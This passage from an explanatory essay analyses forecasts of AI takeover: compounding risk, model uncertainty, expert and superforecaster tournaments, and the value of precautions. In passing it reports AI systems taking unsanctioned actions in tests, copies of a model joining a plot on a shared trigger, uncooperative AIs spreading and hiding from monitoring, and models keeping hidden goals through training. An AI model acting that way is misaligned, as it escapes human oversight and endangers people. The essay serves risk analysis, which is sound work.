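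The argument also assumes that the yearly risk is known. Suppose the forecaster's 10% is really an average, because she thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 20% or zero. The probability of takeover within 20 years is then 49% instead of 88%. Each year without a takeover would also be evidence that the risk is zero, so the years are correlated in the same way as the steps in Soares's list. After ten such years, she should put the next year's risk at about 2%.

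In careful versions of the argument, something will happen eventually unless something else stops it. Critics answer that the same reasoning would prove that AI will become safe, since a lasting solution breaks no law of physics, many people are working on one, and hardly anybody wants them to fail. If the reasoning applies to both takeover and lasting safety, it matters which happens first.

Let d be the yearly chance of disaster and s the yearly chance of reaching lasting safety, after which disaster can no longer happen. If neither happens this year, the situation next year is the same, so the probability P that disaster comes first satisfies P = d + (1 − d − s)P. This gives

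P = d / (d + s)

If each year brings a 2% chance of disaster and an 8% chance of lasting safety, the probability that disaster ever happens is 20%. With no chance of lasting safety, disaster would eventually be certain, though at 2% a year it would take about 34 years to become 50% likely.

To be 95% confident that disaster will come first, a person has to think it 19 times as likely as lasting safety in any given year. The yearly chance of disaster can be only 2%, as long as the yearly chance of lasting safety is about 0.1%. MIRI's pessimism about present methods is more about a low chance of lasting safety than about a high yearly chance of disaster, since its researchers see almost no prospect that those methods will produce a lasting solution.

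By the same formula, a slowdown that halves both chances, to 1% and 4%, leaves the eventual probability of disaster at 20% and only delays the outcome. If the slowdown instead lowers the chance of disaster to 0.5% but lets safety research continue almost as before, at 6%, the eventual probability falls to about 8%. A pause in building more powerful AI therefore does the most good if safety research doesn't depend on having more powerful AI to study.

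### Why a rate in testing is not the chance of takeover

Evaluations in 2026 found that AI systems took unsanctioned actions in only a fraction of identical test runs, but nobody can calculate the odds of a takeover from those rates. An unsanctioned action is at most one step in a takeover, and the tests leave out the later steps. The odds also depend on how many times a model is run. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 runs will misbehave about 100 times a day if companies run it a million times a day.

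Those runs may also be correlated. Suppose that each of 100 copies of a model has a 10% chance of joining a plot. If the copies decide independently, the chance that all of them join is one in 10<sup>100</sup>. If they all respond to the same trigger in the same way, it is 10%. A test that runs one copy at a time would show the same 10% rate in both cases.

EleutherAI has modelled how such behaviour might spread, treating AI labour as either cooperative or uncooperative. People and cooperative AIs accidentally produce some uncooperative labour as they build new systems ("leakage"). They also develop better monitoring, while uncooperative AIs produce more of their own kind and get better at hiding. With EleutherAI's best-guess settings, about a quarter of AI labour ends up uncooperative, and small changes to the settings produce a full takeover. The quarter is a share of AI labour, not a probability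 of takeover, and EleutherAI stresses that several of the settings are very uncertain.

Small changes can matter a lot. If each uncooperative system leads to 0.9 others on average, each one that leaks out produces an average of ten in total, counting itself, before the chain dies out. At an average of 1.1, the expected number keeps growing until something intervenes, even if the leakage rate is the same.

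EleutherAI thinks almost all of today's uncooperative behaviour comes from leakage, because misbehaving models can't yet keep themselves going without human help. We can therefore learn little from today's rates about how fast such behaviour would spread once models could do that. These rates also include only the misbehaviour that testers notice. EleutherAI suggests keeping old models and testing them again with newer methods. If a test once caught a model misbehaving in 2% of runs, and a better test now catches the same model in 3%, the original test missed at least a third of the misbehaviour.

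## How confident a forecast of takeover can be

A forecaster can combine her probabilities correctly and still be badly wrong, because the argument she took them from may be unsound. Doubt about whether the argument or model behind a probability is sound is called model uncertainty. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out how model uncertainty affects a forecast, using the example of the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth.

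### Trusting the argument

Physicists estimated the risk from a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, at less than two in a billion for each year it ran. Their reasoning took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated. They argued for the collider's safety partly on the grounds that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Earth has survived, but they overlooked that nobody would be here to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. The collider had been running for five years before anyone noticed this gap and repaired the argument.

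Let D be takeover after somebody builds a superintelligence, and let A be the claim that a forecaster's argument about it is sound. Then

P(D) = P(D|A) × P(A) + P(D|not A) × P(not A)

where the upright bar means "given". Suppose that if the argument is sound, takeover is 99% likely. She trusts the argument at 80%, and she thinks takeover would still be 20% likely if it turned out to be unsound. Her overall probability is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 83%. To reach 95%, she would have to trust the argument at 95%.

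In this table, the "fallback" is the probability she would give if the argument failed:

| Trust in the argument | Argument gives 99%, fallback 20% | Argument gives 99%, fallback 50% | Argument gives 1%, fallback 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 83% | 89% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 91% | 94% | 2.9% |
| 95% | 95% | 97% | 2.0% |
| 99% | 98% | 99% | 1.2% |

Yudkowsky once gave a journalist a figure of 99.5% for the chance of takeover. Someone who would put that chance at 20% if the argument for takeover were wrong can reach 99.5% only by being more than 99% confident that the argument is right, even if the argument, when right, makes takeover certain.

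The last column shows that the formula limits confident optimism in the same way. Someone with the same fallback who was 95% confident in a proof that takeover is impossible would still put the risk at 1%. Ord and colleagues are mainly interested in tiny risks, but they point out that doubt about an argument also lowers very high estimates. It changes mid-range estimates much less. If an argument gives 30%, trusting it at only 80% lowers the result to 28%.

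A confidence of 95% or more is a lot to place in an argument about something that has never happened. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all papers were scrutinised as closely as those in the top journals, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. They divide possible flaws into mistakes of theory, modelling and calculation. When Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, his theory was at fault, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. A forecast of takeover could go wrong in all three ways. Its theory of how capable minds behave might be false, it might model a contest among many parties as one between two, or it might multiply probabilities as if they were independent when they are not.

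However, an unsound argument for takeover doesn't make takeover unlikely. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release between four and eight megatons. It released 15 because they had left one reaction out of their model.

A forecaster can become more confident by finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If she trusts two independent arguments at 80% each, there is only a 4% chance that both fail, and the overall probability in the first example rises from 83% to 96%. Physicists built the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider in layers like this. Any tiny black holes it made should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge that would make them either harmless or detectable elsewhere in nature. If they were both stable and neutral, the dangerous kinds would already have destroyed stars that astronomers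 can still see. Stories of how an AI might take over don't work as separate layers, because nearly all of them depend on an AI persistently pursuing a goal in conflict with human control and would fail together if that premise were wrong.

### Which way ignorance pushes

People who agree about how far to trust an argument can still disagree about what to assume without it. Yudkowsky thinks that ignorance makes the outlook worse, because survival is a narrow target and people who don't understand what they are building will miss it. Karnofsky took the opposite view, calling takeover a fairly specific event and putting the burden of proof on those who predict it.

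The economist Tyler Cowen goes further in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), arguing that nobody is good at predicting even the medium-term effects of a radical new technology. When printing began, no one foresaw the scientific revolution or the wars of religion. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including extinction. He also suspects that long discussion makes people gloomier than they should be, because it is easier to describe how things could be destroyed than how a complicated future would hold together. He advises going ahead with AI while continuing to work on alignment, some of which he has funded.

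In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses the term "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" for the step from "nobody knows what will happen" to "so it will be fine". If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, people would have no idea what was going to happen, and they wouldn't find that reassuring.

Alexander tries to improve Cowen's argument by suggesting that inventions rarely kill everyone. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since farming began has done so, which suggests a risk near zero. But we could also count the dozen or so times that a more intelligent human species has succeeded an older one. The older species died out every time, which suggests a risk near 100%. Neither comparison is very close, because no earlier invention could make plans, and no earlier species designed its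 successor or decided when to release it. Alexander argues that choosing one comparison over the other requires a justification, which Cowen doesn't give.

A hundred possible futures need not be equally likely or equally specific, so takeover being one of them does not make its probability one in a hundred. The aliens might want to study us, or they might belong to a religion that requires them to hand out gingerbread every 555 galactic years, and it would be odd to give those two possibilities the same probability. Cowen's agnosticism is a good reason to doubt a detailed story such as Sable's, but a much weaker reason to doubt takeover in general, because the probability of takeover is the sum over every route that leads to it.

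Alexander put the risk of extinction at 33%. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it 50%, and that any other number needs a reason. This rule can't provide a fallback forecast either, because a person who knew nothing about sudden takeover, gradual disempowerment and lasting human control would have to give each of them 50%, for a total of 150%.

A reader of *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* pointed out that if everyone were radically uncertain, the optimists would become more pessimistic and the pessimists more optimistic. The formula above has the same effect. As trust in the argument falls, an extreme estimate moves towards the fallback, so ignorance can't justify a forecast of either 99% or 0.1%.

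Cowen also answers the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He thinks the long period of stability that Americans have enjoyed is ending anyway, so keeping it isn't an option. He may be right, but to choose between two uncertain futures, a person needs some idea of which is more dangerous. Cowen has such an idea, since he expects the benefits of AI to outweigh the harm considerably. That is a forecast, and so is his statement that international cooperation was not on the table. The United States and China have since agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which is very modest cooperation but more than he expected.

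### Whether governments should use the number

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to governments relying on such forecasts, though not to people making them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, and that none of them works here.

A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar cases, as a car insurer does, or by calculating from a reliable theory. Astronomers use both methods for asteroids, since they have observed thousands of small impacts and know enough physics to work out how often large ones should occur. But there are no cases similar to AI extinction, and nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will behave. Someone forecasting AI extinction can therefore offer only her own judgement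 and her record of being right about other things.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record doesn't show that a forecaster can judge the probability of rare events. If one forecaster always knows the true probability, and another is just as good except that she never goes below 1%, the second will overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. But it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the first would score better.

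This problem mostly affects low estimates. It takes far fewer forecasts to show that a forecaster is too sure that events will happen. If she gives 99.5% to each of 100 events and only 95 happen, she has been wrong five times in a hundred when she expected to be wrong about once in two hundred. But there will never be a hundred takeovers to check, and her record on elections is weak evidence of her judgement about AI.

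Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates of the risk are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They accept that there are also reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they think anyone who wants to restrict what others may do bears the burden of proof. They want governments to choose policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible.

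A reader replied that this uncertainty also undermines Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know this. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that officials can't always wait for better numbers. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, its engineers had only their own contested judgement, with no large trials to support it, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch. When doing nothing is one of the choices, people have to work with rough probabilities. Some of these probabilities are far from tiny, so worrying about AI doesn't commit anyone to worrying about every far-fetched disaster.

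Another reader comments that a low probability of takeover may depend on precautions that nobody has taken yet, so a low forecast doesn't show that those precautions are unnecessary. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid on course for the Earth, and everyone is sure that engineers will deflect it. The probability of an impact is then close to zero, but the engineers still have to deflect the asteroid.

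### What experts and superforecasters say

The most thorough attempt to get experts to agree on a number was the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 89 experts and 80 superforecasters made forecasts, explained them and earned money if they changed one another's minds, but few people changed theirs. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts were above 12% and a quarter were below 0.25%.

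The formula for model uncertainty also applies to the superforecasters. A forecaster who gives 0.38% and has a fallback of 20% must be at least 98% confident in her reasons for optimism. She could reasonably have a lower fallback for extinction than for takeover, since people could lose control of the future and survive.

In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute chose 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together, they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their views.

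Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from a newer panel, which answered in May and June 2026. It asked about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert's answers depended on how fast AI improves:

| Catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
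| If progress by 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

AI is a capable assistant in the slow case and can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work in the rapid one. Neither row is a forecast of takeover, because a bloodless takeover wouldn't count as a catastrophe here, while an engineered plague that terrorists made with an obedient AI might. Some forecasters also gave lower answers because they expected people to respond to smaller disasters with protective rules in time to prevent a catastrophe. The median expert thought it as likely as not that American, British or EU authorities would restrict the release of an AI model on safety grounds by 2030.

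Surveys show how worried various groups are, but people who know the same facts can differ widely in how worried they are. Surveys can still help a government learn how much risk people will accept. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that most of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of leading the world in AI.

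### How the forecasts have done so far

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts had expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

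They had made the opposite mistake about green technology, overestimating how cheap hydrogen would be and greatly overestimating how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither was more accurate than simply predicting no change or predicting that current trends would continue, though many of the questions were about rare events or slow trends, which favored those simple predictions. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

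The superforecasters seem to have learned from this. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median superforecaster expects AI to reach an 80% success rate by 2028 on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert expects this by 2030.

Forecasts reaching decades ahead are harder to check. Open Philanthropy found that many old ones were too vague to score, and that the information needed to judge others is hard to find or doesn't exist. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scores some. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and generalists how likely it was that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes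 to national borders. The last outcomes were known in 2022.

Specialists forecast better than generalists on nuclear weapons, but not on borders, even in the short run. Accuracy fell as forecasts reached further ahead, and it fell faster on borders. So specialists can predict better than generalists 25 years ahead on some questions. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, and they list serious weaknesses in the study, including few participants, a crude test of who counted as an expert, a flawed probability scale and little time to think.

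They also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. A single event can therefore determine who looks like a good forecaster, so one outcome, takeover or no takeover, is weak evidence of who was right.

Tetlock and colleagues also note that people tend to underestimate how quickly a risk adds up over time. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance in five years should give it 67% in 25 if the risk stays constant, but many people would barely raise their first answer. The 2026 panel may have made a similar mistake. If the yearly risk in the rapid case stayed at the experts' level for 2030 to 2050, their figure for 2100 would be about 14% instead of 10%. They may have good reasons to expect the danger to fall after 2050,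 or they may have raised their estimate too little for the longer period.

### What being right about AI progress shows

The experts forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters did, but this does not show that they are also right about extinction. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Someone who had trusted both groups equally on AI progress before that result should now give the experts about 79% of the weight. Multiplying the ratios for all four measures of AI progress would give odds of 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that overstates the evidence because the measures tend to rise together.

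But even someone who trusted the experts completely would only raise their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.38% to 3%. Both groups in the test thought extinction unlikely, so the test can't support an estimate of 95%.

It also tested only one part of the forecast. Questions about mathematics benchmarks bear on whether people will soon build very capable AI, but much less on whether that AI would be misaligned or would win. A superforecaster might have given a 10% chance to superintelligence this century and a 4% chance to extinction if it arrived, for a total of 0.4%. If the last few years persuaded her to raise the first number to 50%, her total would rise to 2%, so she could admit a large mistake about AI and still think that humanity will almost certainly survive.

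The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

That no AI has taken over yet is also weak evidence about whether one will. Suppose one person thinks takeover is 95% likely by 2100 but had given it only a 2% chance of happening by now, while another had given it almost no chance by now. The first person gave a 98% chance to there being no takeover yet, and the second gave nearly 100%, so its absence should hardly change anyone's mind. Better tests would be events that the two sides expect at different rates before a takeover is possible, such as models that keep pursuing a hidden goal through further training, or companies that repeatedly find and remove such goals.

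### Many safe worlds and a few dangerous ones

A single figure for the risk can hide much disagreement about what it consists of. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay published under the name Froolow, Bates tries to show what the average hides. The method comes from a paper by Sandberg, Ord and Eric Drexler about why we see no alien civilizations. Suppose God tossed a coin and made ten billion civilizations if it landed heads and none if it landed tails. The average is five billion, but an empty sky would only mean that the coin had landed tails.

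Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's argument that assumes somebody builds AGI. Fourteen of them considered themselves at least marginally expert. Bates then simulated 5,000 possible worlds. For each world, a computer picked one person's estimate for each step at random and multiplied the estimates together.

In about half of these worlds, the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI was below 3%. In about 5% of them, it was 50% or more. Most results are low because the risk is found by multiplying six answers together, so one low answer greatly reduces the risk and a high answer can't raise it again. For example, if four answers are 60%, one is 10% and one is 100%, the risk is 1.3%.

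Bates's headline figure is 1.6%, which comes from averaging the logarithms of the odds. Multiplying the ordinary averages of the answers gives 18.7%. A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the forum version of the essay, argues that the ordinary average is the right one for betting or spending money. Suppose the chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and the bet pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. The ordinary average chance is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives about 9%, so anyone who used that figure would expect to lose money and turn down a good bet.

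The commenter put the ordinary average of Bates's worlds at 9.65%. If the computer really drew each answer independently, the average should be closer to 18.7%. Either way, the spread of the answers is no reason to lower the overall probability to 1.6%. Bates replied that both averages leave out the spread, which is the interesting part.

The spread is also less certain than it looks, because Bates's method mixed different people's answers. Suppose half the respondents say 90% to each of two questions and half say 10%. If each respondent's answers are kept together, half the worlds have a risk of 81% and half have 1%. If the answers are mixed, half the worlds have a risk of 9%, which no respondent believes, and the average falls from 41% to 25%. Someone who thinks alignment is hard may well also think a misaligned AI is hard to contain, so the method probably produces too few very dangerous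 worlds. It also treats disagreement among 42 people as if it were a list of the ways the world might be.

Bates is probably right that people should put more effort into finding out which kind of world they live in, for instance by studying how hard alignment is and whether people could contain a misaligned AI. Most of the simulated worlds are fairly safe, but if ours is not one of them, the risk is much higher than the average across all of them.

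### How much a small improvement is worth

The exact number may not matter to someone like Quirk, who would oppose building a superintelligence regardless, but it matters a lot to someone deciding what kind of work to do.

Elo ratings show why. A little extra training is most likely to change the result of a chess match against an equal, and will probably not change the result against a much stronger or much weaker opponent. The Elo formula treats an improvement as multiplying a player's odds of winning by some factor, and many precautions against takeover might work in roughly the same way.

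If p is the probability of takeover, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds, L, are the natural logarithm of the odds. Solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−L</sup>)

The slope of this curve shows how much the probability changes for each unit of log-odds:

dp/dL = p(1 − p)

A whole unit is a large change, since it divides the odds by about 2.7, and the rule is only accurate for small ones. Here is what happens if a precaution lowers the log-odds by a tenth of a unit, which cuts the odds of takeover by about 10%:

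| Probability of takeover | p(1 − p) | Fall in the probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 83% | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The same precaution saves 25 times as much at 50% as at 99%. (At the low end, a small fall can still be worth a great deal, because a tenth of a percentage point of everyone alive is about eight million people.)

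The forecaster who began with an argument for 99% and ended at 83% shouldn't use the table's row for 83%, because her 83% is an average of two cases. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk is 99% and a 20% chance that it is 20%. The average of p(1 − p) over those cases is 0.8 × 0.0099 + 0.2 × 0.16, or about 0.04, which is less than a third of the figure in the table. About four-fifths of that 0.04 comes from the case in which her argument is wrong, so she should choose most of her precautions as if it were wrong, even though she expects a takeover.

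The commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* makes a similar point with urns. Suppose someone picks an urn at random and draws a ball, with a 10% chance overall that the ball is dangerous. Let p be the share of dangerous balls in an urn. If p is about 10% in every urn, p(1 − p) averages 0.09. If almost all the balls are dangerous in one urn in ten and hardly any are in the rest, the average is only 0.002, and slightly changing the urns' contents achieves very little. This average equals the chance part of a forecaster's uncertainty, so ordinary precautions help most where the outcome depends most on chance.

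But somebody who can influence which urn gets picked is in a different position. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people build a superintelligence, and a treaty would lower that chance to 70%. If takeover is 99% likely once they build one, the treaty reduces the overall risk by 9.9 percentage points, while the small precaution in the table reduces it by less than 0.1. If takeover is 50% likely, the treaty reduces the risk by 5 points and the precaution by 2. MIRI's preference for stopping the work over making it a little safer therefore follows naturally from its estimate. Someone who puts the risk near 50% has good reason to pursue both.
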